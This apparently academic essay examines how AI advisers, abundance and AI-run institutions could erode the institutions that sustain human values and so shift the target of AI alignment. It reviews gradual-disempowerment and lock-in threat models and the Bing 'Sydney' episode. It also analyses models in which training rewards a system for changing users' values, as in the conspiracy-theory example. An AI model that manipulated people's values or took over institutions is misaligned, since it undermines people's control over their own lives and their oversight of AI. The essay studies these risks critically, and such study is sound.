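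Values would more likely change through habit. In Peysakhovich and Rand's experiment, less than 20 minutes of rewarded cooperation made people more generous to strangers afterwards. Similarly, a person whose AI adviser takes her side in hundreds of conversations might become slower to apologise, even in quarrels she never mentions to it. The habit could fade if she changed advisers or her friends objected. Cheng and colleagues studied one conversation per person, so their results don't show whether such a habit would last.

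The loss would probably be limited for a woman of fifty, who learned to apologise long ago, even if she now does it less often. A child still has to learn how. If Heyes is right that children come to think in terms of rules because adults correct them and give them reasons, an AI system might help, since it can patiently explain why reading a sister's diary is wrong when a tired parent would just say no. But it can't show the child an adult who has lost an argument and has to live with the other person afterwards. It is also unclear whether she would take its reasons as seriously as those of someone whose good opinion she needs.

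Researchers could study the effect of AI advisers by following children in schools that introduce them at different times and recording how the children behave in real disputes, including who apologises when no teacher is watching. Following the children into adulthood would take ten years or more, and by then they would be using very different AI systems from the ones they started with.

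## Institutions that continue but no longer need people

Abundance and AI advisers could lead people to leave their institutions. But an institution could also keep its name, rules and services while AI takes over the work inside it. Suppose the town pays for the care of the daughter's father. Nurses wash him, a social worker decides how many hours of help he gets, and an elected council sets the budget, which comes partly from taxes on wages like the daughter's. If AI did the nursing and the assessments and drafted a budget for councillors to approve, he might get better care than before. His daughter could still complain and vote. But no nurse could go on strike or quietly stay an extra ten minutes, and the council might no longer depend on taxes from anybody's wages.

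An institution that runs on AI could go on shaping people's values, unlike one that dissolves. Children would still go to school and people would still learn from courts what counts as fair, even if AI wrote the lessons and the rulings. The alignment target could therefore change even if step 4 of the argument were false and institutions did not weaken at all.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that AI could take over most human roles in the economy, government and culture without any AI system rebelling. Each firm or ministry would have a good reason to hand over the next task, and people would gradually lose influence over all of them. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become irreversible and even end in human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that dependence on AI permanently disempowers people only if they also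 lose every realistic means of regaining influence.

### Why it matters who does the work

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people have even more influence because little gets done without them. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply the coffee customers want because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because somebody needs their work. Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

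It is hard to measure how much this need matters, because no society has ever been without it. But there is some evidence from England, where farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that places close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. Parliament extended the vote the next year, though not to the labourers.

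However, rulers who need people do not always serve them. Slave plantations depended entirely on human work, but doing necessary work seems to give people influence only if they can refuse it. Kulveit and colleagues attribute mass schooling to governments' need for citizens and cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, but her research suggests that many governments built schools after civil conflicts to make the poor more obedient. A government that no longer needed educated workers might keep its schools for that purpose.

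AI could make it pointless for people to refuse to work for an institution, because the institution could run without them. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep people in charge of decisions to lose business to firms that don't. Students and employers may also stop investing in a skill before AI has mastered it, because they expect that AI will. People could still grow richer for a while from shares or government payments, even as a smaller part of the economy served them. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

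### Governments that live on oil

Some governments already depend little on their citizens' work. Political scientists call a state funded mainly by income from oil or minerals a rentier state. Many such countries are poorer and worse governed than one would expect, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could have the same effect everywhere. A government funded by taxes on wages benefits when its citizens are educated, healthy and free to start businesses, but one funded by oil can neglect most of its citizens as long as enough people keep the wells running. If AI companies came to pay most taxes, other governments would have the same reason to neglect their citizens.

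But oil money does not determine how rulers behave. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each kept the same autocrat and earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 but were still at 109. Drago and Laine take these figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think that oil-rich rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. If so, Oman is not a reassuring example, because AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that fear.

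Norway is more encouraging. It was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and it has since saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. Drago and Laine also cite research in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. However, only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue comes from oil, and most of the rest depends on people who work. Norway shows that good institutions can withstand a large income from oil, but not that they would last if the government needed nobody's taxes.

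Researchers also disagree about whether oil is to blame. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that they did not become less democratic as they came to depend more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that oil began to hold back democracy around 1980, after many governments had taken over their oil fields from foreign companies. If they are right, much depends on who receives the money. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems, and thousands of other firms use them, so taxing the profits would be more like taxing ordinary businesses than selling state-owned oil. The companies' need for people might then fall well before governments' did.

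In other ways AI could be worse than oil. Rulers who expect their oil to run out have a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do, but AI will not run out. AI could also replace the soldiers and officials whom a ruler has to keep loyal, which oil cannot do.

The analogy is weakest where people have power that does not come from their work. Pensioners in rich democracies mostly produce little that governments can tax, yet governments spend heavily on them. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger people expect to grow old. The father in the example would show that a state can look after people it does not need. But he lives among workers who pay for his pension and could bring the country to a halt, and nobody knows whether votes would be enough without those workers.

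Drago and Laine also suggest a link to values, citing the historian Ian Morris, who argues that people's values have tended to follow how their society makes a living. Most farming societies accepted rigid hierarchies, while industrial ones came to prize freedom and education, which also made them richer. If Morris is right, people whom nobody has a reason to educate might eventually stop thinking they are owed an education. But he compares a few very broad types of society, so his theory is little help in predicting how quickly this would happen or which values would be lost.

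### Culture that spreads without people

The cultural part of the argument bears most directly on values. Vallinder's *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution* explains how values can evolve roughly as species do. People differ in what they value, they learn values from one another, and some values spread better than others. Early Christians, for example, nursed the sick during two major plagues in the Roman Empire. According to the sociologist Rodney Stark, this helped more of them survive and was one reason their numbers grew by about 40% per decade, from 1,000 in the year 40 to 34 million in 350.

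Harmful values can spread, but until now they could not outlast the people who held them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have children, had several thousand members in the 19th century and now have a handful. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence on living believers a weak safeguard, but one that culture has always had. If AI systems wrote most texts, chose which ones people saw and learned from the results, an idea could spread because it suited those systems, even if it harmed the people who believed it.

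Some evidence suggests that AI systems choose differently from people. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis et al., 2024) had AI models choose between two advertisements for the same product, one written by a person and the other by a model. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed a later version of this experiment with five models. All five chose GPT-4's descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, whereas human judges chose them 36% of the time. The models did not clearly favour their own writing over other models' writing. A seller could therefore use the same style for all of them, which makes the pressure on human writers more uniform.

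This is only a preference about prose, though, and the models are now old. Human judges in the original experiment also preferred GPT-4's summaries of scientific papers, by 167 choices to 88, so the models may just be choosing the better summaries.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) bears more directly on values. Its researchers asked models to improve people's social media posts while keeping the meaning. One of them, Google's Gemma 3, made posts more favourable on average towards every topic tested except atheism, where it made them less favourable. The shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the text placed before the request became more conservative, so whoever writes a system's instructions may be able to choose the direction of the shift. But posts can change without their authors or readers changing what they value.

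Even a small influence could matter if it always pushed in the same direction. Bisin and Verdier's model of upbringing can be extended to include AI. Suppose that half of all children take after their parents, a quarter copy another adult and a quarter copy an AI system. If q is the share of adults who believe in looking after their parents, and s is the share of the AI's answers that support this duty, then the share in the next generation is

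q′ = ¾q + ¼s

If q starts at 90% and s stays at 50%, belief in the duty falls to 80% after one generation and about 73% after two, and eventually approaches 50%. If only one child in ten copied the AI, belief would fall more slowly but approach the same level, because the AI still would not learn from people. If developers kept retraining the system on what people currently believe, s would follow q and the decline would stop. Parents might also try harder to pass on a value they saw disappearing. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why it matters whether an AI system's values respond to people's.

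People do have some control over this. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that human preferences shape AI, because people choose which systems to use. The response to Microsoft's chatbot Bing also supports this. In 2023 it sometimes took on a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, later models learned from them, and even another company's model could imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an early example of culture that spreads because machines reproduce it easily. But people noticed the pattern, and companies now usually train their models not to behave like Sydney.

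They may be slower to reject a system they like, such as one that flatters them. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) goes further and argues that people could not recognise such a change in their culture at all, because it would also change the values they used to judge it. Sahoo calls the change "self-concealing". The claim is too strong for adults, who remember what they used to care about and often complain that the young do not care about it. It is more plausible for children who have known nothing else. If some countries or religious communities kept AI out of their schools, people elsewhere would still have something to compare themselves with.

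People might also have a lively culture of their own and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists produce remarkable work that reaches a wide audience, even though the surrounding society makes most of the decisions that affect them.

### Whether people would stop it

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and governments can influence those expected to restrain them, such as voters and a free press. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to sway both politicians and public opinion. Protecting people in one area can also reduce their influence in another. If AI took people's jobs and the government supported them, they would have an income, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. If the government then regulated AI-made culture to protect them, it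 would also gain power over what they read.

At first, this may involve people and AI working together. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with such teams before they compete with AI systems acting alone. If the teams are more efficient but their work expresses different values from those of people working without AI, a growing share of important work could move away from human values while people still put their names to it.

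*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has been resilient partly because its many parts fail in different ways. A bad decision by one newspaper or ministry need not affect the others. If the same few AI models advised all of them, they could all make the same mistake at once. Żatuchin's finding that different models share a taste is a minor example of how similar they can be.

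In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only the processes that would make matters worse. People who lose their jobs or their influence tend to organise, and the resulting conflict could redirect or reverse the change. He also expects responses to differ between countries. For example, the European Union might protect workers, and the Chinese Communist Party might restrict any technology that threatened its control.

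He is right that the original argument says too little about resistance, but his examples show how much its success depends on timing. The Luddites, who broke textile machines from 1811, did not stop mechanisation. In 2023, American film and television writers went on strike for almost five months and won limits on the use of AI because the studios still needed them. Resistance is therefore most likely to work before AI can replace the people who resist, but at that stage many of them may not yet see a reason to resist.

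### Whether competition would preserve recognisable values

Vallinder argues that a value lasts only if it survives competition with other values. He also warns that AI could end some of the conflicts that have changed values in the past. A revolution, for example, usually needs soldiers to change sides, and automated soldiers might not. Values could then stop changing, a danger known as value lock-in. He therefore favours a world in which different ways of life can compete, and discusses proposals to support this with free speech and fairly free migration. But migration rewards good societies only if countries have a reason to admit newcomers. Drago and Laine think that reason is mainly economic and would disappear with human work.

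In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, the AI researcher Millidge is more hopeful about competition than writers who fear that many competing AI systems would lose every value except the pursuit of power and resources. Millidge argues that human values came from harsh competition, in which groups whose members cooperated did better than groups whose members fought one another. Friendship helps people find allies, anger leads them to punish cheats, and they use ideas like justice and honour to teach the young to cooperate. AI systems that had to deal with one another might develop similar values.

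Millidge thinks this would happen only if no AI system were stronger than all the others combined, and if the systems gained from dealing with one another and remembered which ones had cheated. They would also have to be unable to calculate every consequence, because people follow a rule like "do not steal" partly to avoid working out each time whether stealing would benefit them. He admits that AI systems might not meet these conditions, since they might read one another's thoughts, merge, or calculate when to betray a partner.

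The most important reply comes from a commenter on the published transcript, who argues that cooperating because it is useful differs from caring about a friend. The commenter compares useful habits to a child's habit of asking his parents for lifts, which he drops as soon as he can drive. An AI system that was friendly because friendliness was useful would stop when it was no longer useful, so by the definition used here it would not value friendship.

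Gehlen argued, and Peysakhovich and Rand's experiment suggests, that when people learn to cooperate, their cooperation can become more than calculation. But this may depend on how human habits and feelings work, and there is no good reason to assume that AI systems would change in the same way.

Even if institutions did continue, they might not include people. Humans cooperate with one another but keep chickens in cages, because chickens have nothing to bargain with. In a later comment that appears to be his, Millidge accepts that cooperation among AI systems need not involve humans, but hopes that direct brain-computer links could let people take part. Without something like that, his argument is mainly about what AI systems would value. It leaves open whether the daughter's grandchildren would still value fairness or family in a world where AI systems had good reasons to be fair to each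 other.

### Signs that it is happening

Researchers could detect dissolving institutions by counting closed churches, cancelled choir rehearsals and couples who never marry. These numbers might hardly change if institutions kept running without needing people, and courts could even become busier. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an outcome in which people keep their votes and formal authority but automated processes make the real decisions. High election turnout would then be weak evidence that voters still influence those decisions.

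Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much national income goes to workers and to AI, how many major business decisions AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. Drago and Laine would watch where governments get their revenue. In 2022 the average rich country got 11.5% of its tax revenue from companies, and Drago and Laine would worry if the mix of sources began to resemble an oil state's. But the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, close to Norway's share from oil, and the two governments treat their citizens very differently. Workers' share of income has also fallen in many countries since the 1980s, and that decline began long before AI could have caused it.

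For culture, Sahoo proposes an index that combines how much popular work people create, how much of its distribution they decide, how much they interact with one another instead of with AI, and how varied the results are. Citizens' assemblies would help decide how much each part counts. The index would measure participation, but people can take part without influencing the outcome. For example, if a human editor approved every article an AI system recommended, those approvals would still count as human decisions.

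Seeing what happens when people refuse would be more informative. Officials who almost never reject an AI system's advice may have stopped checking it, or the advice may be good. A government could test them by inserting deliberately bad recommendations, much as some airports show luggage screeners fake images of weapons to see whether they notice.

Researchers can also check whether policy follows public opinion, provided they know how closely it did so before AI. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied 1,779 policy questions in the United States from 1981 to 2002. They found that average citizens had little independent influence once the preferences of the rich and of organised interests were taken into account. Critics replied that the rich and the average citizen usually want the same thing, which makes their influence hard to separate. Either way, only a decline from the pre-AI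 level could count as evidence that AI had weakened the public's influence.

To detect an effect on values, researchers could ask people and the most widely used AI systems the same questions every year. If heavy users' answers moved towards the systems' while the systems' answers did not change, people would be adapting to the AI, as in the example of the duty to parents.

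## How changing values move the alignment target

If people's values changed as institutions weakened, whether the alignment target also changed would depend on which target developers had chosen. They could make an AI system serve the values people held on a certain date, the values people hold at each moment, the values they would hold after careful reflection, or norms they had agreed on.

An AI system that arranges the father's care could follow what his family wanted when they installed it, what they want this week, what they would want if they understood the situation better, or rules the town had adopted for the care of old people. These four targets lead to much the same arrangements as long as everyone thinks children should visit their parents, but they start to conflict once people stop thinking so.

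### How AI can change the values it is judged by

Some predictions change the outcome they predict, which researchers call performative prediction. For example, a widely believed forecast that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that this is common wherever predictions concern people. In Großmann's example from policing, a computer model sends more officers to a district, they observe more crime there, and the model then uses their reports to send even more officers. His "performative target shift" is the same process applied to people's values.

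*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how training could reward a system for changing the values it is judged by. In the usual mathematical model, a system's actions change the world, and a fixed rule scores the results. Carroll and colleagues let the actions change the scoring rule too, because the rule represents a person's values, which can change.

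In the paper's main example, a system repeatedly chooses whether to show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. At first Bob dislikes them and gives the system −100 points for showing him one. But seeing them makes him a believer, and he then gives it 100 points each time it shows him more. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's scores, it loses points at the first step, breaks even at the second and is ahead from the third, without anyone having to intend this result.

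Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general version. Suppose a person can change only once, and the system can earn a higher average score from the changed person than from the unchanged one. A system that plans far enough ahead will then do best by causing the change.

The father could be in Bob's position. He gives the care system a low rating on days when nobody visits. The system can't make his daughter visit, but it can become such good company that he stops minding her absence, and his ratings then rise.

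An AI system could also change values without persuading anybody. If machines took over most care in the town, fewer people would expect visits, and those who didn't would be satisfied with a care system that never arranged one. Developers might not prevent this by forbidding their systems to manipulate users. The change would be hard to detect from conversation records, because no single conversation would have caused it.

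The mathematics shows that training can create an incentive to influence people, but it doesn't show how often real systems act on that incentive. Experiments have shown that AI can change some opinions and intentions, which supports only part of the argument.

### Values fixed at a date

Developers could try to prevent the feedback by recording people's values once and holding the system to that record. If they recorded Bob's original views, the system would never show him a conspiracy theory. But if they recorded his views when he already believed in conspiracy theories, the system would keep him a believer and try to change his mind back if he stopped believing. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Making a new record later might not help, because Bob would still be a believer and would ask for more conspiracy theories.

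If the target is fixed, losing an institution can move people's values away from it but can't move the target itself, so step 5 of the argument is literally false here. Suppose the town recorded in 2026 that good children visit their parents often, and by 2060 few people believed it. A system that kept reminding the daughter's grandchildren to visit their parents would be perfectly aligned with the record, but they might find it a nuisance.

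The record also leaves out many details. Relatives and neighbours used to decide what counted as "often" and which excuses were good enough. If they stopped, the AI system would have to decide, and only the wording of the values would be fixed.

Serving old values can even help to destroy them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would come to hate the life if he tried it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy. Similarly, many people today would like to be spared the drudgery of looking after their parents. By granting this wish, a system could remove the daily practice from which their children would have learned a duty to care for parents.

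### Values tracked as they change

A system that keeps updating its picture of people's values avoids holding them to values they no longer have. But step 5 is also most clearly true of this target. When the family stopped caring about visits, the system would stop arranging them, and nothing would have gone wrong by its own standard.

Even one person's changing values are hard to track. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order a burger. If the assistant obeys, it respects what she wants now but defeats the purpose of her first request.

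Judging an AI system by the values people would have developed without it could remove its incentive to influence them while still letting it track changes in their values. For a single chatbot, researchers could try to estimate those values by following people who do not use it. This comparison would hardly work once AI had changed schools, work and courts, because those changes would also affect people who never used AI.

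Another possibility is to make the system short-sighted, so that it has no incentive to change people in order to score higher later. But some harmful influence raises the score immediately. Misleading headlines, for example, get clicks today and lose readers' trust later. A short-sighted system ignores delayed harm, and much of the harm from losing a custom may come a generation later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible alignment targets and find that each either rewards AI systems for influencing people in ways they may not want or is too cautious to be useful. Their most cautious proposal allows a system to act only if every version of the person it could bring about would rate the outcome at least as highly as the outcome of doing nothing. Under this rule, the system could not act in Bob's case. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the rule would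 probably recommend inaction in most real situations. Inaction also affects institutions. If a town refuses machine care, for example, many daughters will spend their evenings caring for relatives.

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI will influence people and propose limits on how. For example, it should not set people's short-term wants against their longer-term values, and people should endorse what happened to them afterward. Bob would endorse it, because by then he is a convinced believer. Their limits also cover manipulation and false beliefs, which might protect him. But a custom can fade without lies or manipulation, so these limits would do less to protect the duty to visit.

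### A model of people and assistants that learn from each other

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind examine how tracking would affect a whole population. They imagine a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant, and they represent values as positions on a set of scales. V is a user's values, M is the assistant's picture of them, and E, the environment, is the set of values that would serve the user best under current social conditions. E drifts as society changes.

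At each step, the assistant corrects its picture by a fraction λ of the difference between it and the user:

M(t+1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t))

The user changes too:

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E(t) − V(t)) + social influence + random change

Here α is the assistant's influence, and the second fraction, w, is how quickly people learn from the consequences of living by their values. The assistant bases its picture of the user's values on what the user valued in the past, so it pulls the user back towards those earlier values. Social influence pulls users towards the average values of the people they know.

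Tomašev and colleagues work out what happens in the long run if E drifts steadily at speed v, leaving out random change and considering one user and one assistant. Eventually user, assistant and environment all move at the same speed. The assistant moves by λ times the gap between it and the user, so this gap must be v/λ. The user has to keep up with E while the assistant pulls the other way, and therefore lags behind E by

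v(α + λ) / (λw)

The user's lag depends on α, but the gap between user and assistant does not. With the default values of λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002, raising α from 0 to 0.5 makes the lag six times as large.

| AI influence (α) | Learning from the environment (w) | User's lag behind the environment | Gap between user and assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
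| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

A lag of 0.24 means that users hold the values that suited society 120 steps earlier. Anyone who checked the assistant only against its user would find a nearly perfect match in every row. Users would see no reason for concern either, because although in the model they rely on an assistant less as the gap grows, at a gap of 0.02 they would still rely on it more than 99% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

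The last row is an illustration that goes beyond the paper, where w does not represent institutions. But people learn much about the consequences of their values from institutions, as when relatives complain about a missed visit or a court rules against someone who broke a promise. If institutions weakened and people learned from their surroundings only a fifth as fast, w would fall from 0.05 to 0.01. With α held at 0.1, the lag would rise from 0.08 to 0.40. Weaker feedback could therefore matter more than a much more persuasive assistant.

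In Tomašev and colleagues' version of thinner feedback, people see the world partly through their assistants. If four fifths of what a user learned about the environment came from the assistant's picture of it, w would again fall to 0.01, but the assistant's pull would also grow, and the lag would be 0.48.

They prove that, under steady drift, more AI influence always worsens the pair's overall fit with the environment, so the best assistant would have no influence at all. But this result follows almost directly from the assumption that an assistant can only pull people towards their past. A real assistant can also explain a new situation or offer an argument its user has not heard.

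They also ran simulations, typically with 1,000 users and assistants and values on 60 scales. In one, E jumped by 1.5 units and the simulation continued for another 120 steps. Users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α = 0.5 stayed far from E and kept relying on their assistants. The paper describes the second group as trapped, but at least in this case they are only slow to recover, since the paper also proves that users in the basic model always recover from a shock eventually. With the default settings, its equations imply that about 37% of the jump would remain for users with α = 0.5 when the simulation stopped, against 6% for the others, and both figures would still be falling.

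The simplest remedy in the model is an assistant that learns faster. At α = 0.5, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 would cut the lag from 0.24 to 0.06. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that an assistant could reduce its influence when its user is far from E, though developers would need a way to estimate E.

Both remedies help only if people should be moving towards E. The model assumes that the environment sets the right values, and the paper even labels the environment's speed of change "societal progress" in one graph. Tomašev and colleagues concede that society can also change for the worse, for example by eroding human rights, and that an anchor to the past might then protect people.

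If machines look after old people, visiting them may bring less practical benefit, and E moves towards indifference. A daughter who keeps visiting then has a large lag. She is badly adapted in the model's terms, though her father might call her loyal. The lag of 0.40 could then measure how much of an old value people had kept, and an assistant that learned faster would help them lose that value.

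An extended version lets the environment, E, respond to people's values, as laws do when voters change their minds. E moves more slowly in this version because institutions change more slowly when people's values do. If institutions adjust to people's values at the same rate as people learn from the environment (0.05), E drifts at half the speed of the outside drift without AI influence, and at one seventh of that speed with AI influence at α = 0.5. This version is closer to the joint equilibrium in which values and institutions sustain each other, but the outside drift still counts as progress.

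The model also has no births or deaths, so it cannot represent children who grow up without an institution their parents knew. If w fell to zero, the main problem would be random drift rather than lag, because nothing outside the population would keep its values stable. Small changes would accumulate, and the assistants would accept each one as what their users now valued. This is closer to Gehlen's fear that people without institutions would have nothing steady to guide them.

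### Value lock-in

In the simulations, values change slowly, but true value lock-in would stop them from changing. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) considers how such lock-in could last for millions of years. The paper treats a feature of the future as locked in once far fewer outcomes remain possible than before. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

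Values used to be hard to preserve because the people who held them died and their successors had different views. An institution staffed by AI could store an exact description of its values in many places and correct copying errors. If its AI systems' values began to drift, it could consult fresh copies of those systems that had not drifted. To last, it would also need enough power to stop anyone from overthrowing it.

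*AGI and Lock-in* argues only that AI could make it feasible to lock in values, not that this is likely, and it assumes that developers could make AI systems reliably pursue chosen goals. It also notes that some stability might help preserve liberal democracy. An AI-run institution would not need the habits that human institutions depend on, so it could keep a value in force after people had stopped practising it. Which values it preserved would depend on when it began. If people locked in their values after the duty to visit had faded, the institution would preserve their indifference.

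Lock-in might also happen without anyone planning it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of people who are all estimating the same quantity. Each has evidence and also consults an AI system, which learns from everybody's opinions. People don't realise that the system's answer partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own evidence twice and become too confident. The system then learns from these overconfident opinions.

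This can make everyone certain of a wrong answer. It does so if the number of people, multiplied by their trust in the system and by its trust in them, is greater than 1, where a trust of 1 means trusting another's opinion as much as one's own. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough. But Qiu and colleagues note that people may give less weight to one opinion as the group behind it grows. Their model also assumes that the quantity people are estimating has a correct value, and there may be no correct answer to a question like how often a daughter should visit. The model therefore explains false confidence better than it explains a change in values.

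Qiu and colleagues looked for this effect in a year of conversations between 167,062 people and early versions of ChatGPT. If people were converging, the ideas in their messages should become less varied. Ideas related to morality, politics or religion did become less varied in conversations with GPT-4, but they became more varied with GPT-3.5. Variety tended to start falling faster when a new version of a model replaced an old one, as one would expect if the new version had learned from users' recent opinions. Among the heaviest users, all six results were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage. It also covers only what people wrote about, and people can stop mentioning a value without giving it up.

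### Values people would hold on reflection

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a target that depends less on what people want today. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred should consider what he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was.

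Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the same idea to all of humanity. An AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together". It would then act where their wishes agreed. Yudkowsky specified growing up together because he wanted the calculation to include the social influences that make people kinder, rather than show what someone would conclude alone in a padded cell.

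In principle, CEV could correct for the loss of an institution. Suppose the daughter's grandchildren had never visited an old relative and saw no reason to. If they learned how lonely old people had become, and what visits used to mean to both sides, they might want the custom back, and CEV would count that wish.

But Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes the calculation as starting from "currently existing humans", who would be different people in 2080 than in 2026. The calculation also has to predict how they would influence one another, which depends partly on the institutions they are assumed to live under. If it assumed they grew up together in families that no longer visited their old people, it might give a different answer than if it assumed families that did.

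CEV also depends on how strongly people hold their wishes. In Yudkowsky's account, a strong and consistent wish of 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one of 60%. On the weak version of the argument, people who lose an institution may still believe in the duty it supported but feel it less. Their survey answers might not change, but the duty could still lose much of its weight in CEV.

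More knowledge might not make up for this. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change people in ways they cannot properly judge beforehand. Caring for a dying parent may be one such experience. A grandchild could learn every fact about that care and still not know what it had meant to the daughter. However, a powerful enough AI system might predict how the experience would have changed him.

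If everyone reached the same conclusions after enough reflection, whatever values they started with, losing institutions would not move this target. Yudkowsky considers this possible but does not assume it. Where people's wishes are too confused or unpredictable, he wants the system to stop safely instead of guessing. He also does not want to preserve today's values. People once thought slavery normal, and he suggests that later generations may be as horrified by some present custom, perhaps even sending children to school, as we are by slavery. People might therefore, on reflection, approve of ending some institutions. Nobody can yet carry out the procedure, so its result is unknown.

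### Norms that people have agreed on

People can agree on norms without sharing values. Someone who thinks family duty is nonsense and someone who thinks it is sacred can agree that care systems must tell old people the truth and let them refuse treatment. In 2025 Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling proposed aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process, so that people would not first have to agree on what is good. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but replies that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

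Saffron Huang and colleagues (2024) drew up principles for a language model through public deliberation. The resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did as well as before on standard tests. This shows that developers can use rules that come from the public, but one round of deliberation does not show how people would revise those rules as their lives changed.

If people's values drifted, the norms they had agreed on could stay the same for a while, since people can follow a norm without valuing it. The greater danger is losing the institutions that make and maintain the norms. Somebody has to call meetings, decide who may vote, interpret the agreed norms in hard cases and hear complaints. A parliament can survive the loss of many family customs, but a rule that care must be "respectful" would mean little if judges and relatives no longer argued over what it requires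 in particular cases.

Once agreed, the norms can also change the people who live with them. Another version of the model by Tomašev and colleagues includes a fixed set of values that developers build into every assistant. Suppose these values sit at 0 on a scale and a community's own circumstances favour 1. If the assistants learn from the built-in values as fast as from their users (0.1 for each), and α and w have their default values, the community ends up at 0.5 instead of 1. If w falls to 0.01, as in the earlier illustration of weaker institutions, the community ends up at about 0.17. A community with little else to learn from would move most of the way to the built-in values.

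If the townspeople spent years with assistants built on their old rules for the care of old people, and then met again to revise those rules, they might quickly agree to keep them. It would be hard to tell whether they had reached that agreement independently of the assistants' influence.

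## Whether the change would be a loss and what AI should then serve

Even if the alignment target moved, people might not have lost anything worth keeping. Many people have stopped believing that wives should obey their husbands, for example, and few of them want that belief back. Almost any change in values looks like a loss by the old values and progress by the new ones, so judging it fairly requires some other standard.

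### Adorno and Gehlen on the radio

Gehlen and Adorno argued about this in public. Marino (2021) lists five broadcast debates between 1959 and 1967, along with 39 letters, in *Critical theory vs philosophical anthropology on radio and TV*. The two men got on well, although Gehlen had made his career under the regime that drove Adorno into exile. The most relevant debate aired on West German radio in February 1965.

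In *Is sociology a science of man?*, Adorno and Gehlen began by agreeing that there is "no pre-cultural human nature". Adorno added that society forms people down to the core of their psyche, so nobody can foresee what they will become. If they were right, nobody can show that AI has damaged human values by comparing them with the values people would have had without culture. Adorno and Gehlen may have gone too far, since concern for relatives is so widespread, but that concern does not settle how often a daughter should visit. As Marino notes, Adorno also objected to defining human beings by what they have been so far, because what they can become is equally part of what they are.

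Gehlen and Adorno both thought that modern life was wearing away differences of quality, which Gehlen had often described in his books. Adorno blamed exchange, not technology. When people produce for a market, a thing matters for the price it will fetch rather than for its particular qualities. He thought the levelling would stop in a society where people produced what others needed and exchanged nothing, and that the lost qualities could then return "on a higher level".

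Abundance would resemble the society Adorno wanted in that machines could provide for people who had no work to sell. A daughter might then sit with her father, or a retired engineer might teach, without considering what the time was worth. But Adorno also wanted the economic system to stop creating people's needs, and a company that made its AI companion hard to stop using would still be creating one.

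Gehlen called the idea metaphysics and asked whether people in Russia and China, where exchange mattered less, had become any more individual. Adorno admitted that they had not, and called those societies a mockery of a free one. He had no example of a society where production for need had restored anything, so his hope was a conjecture.

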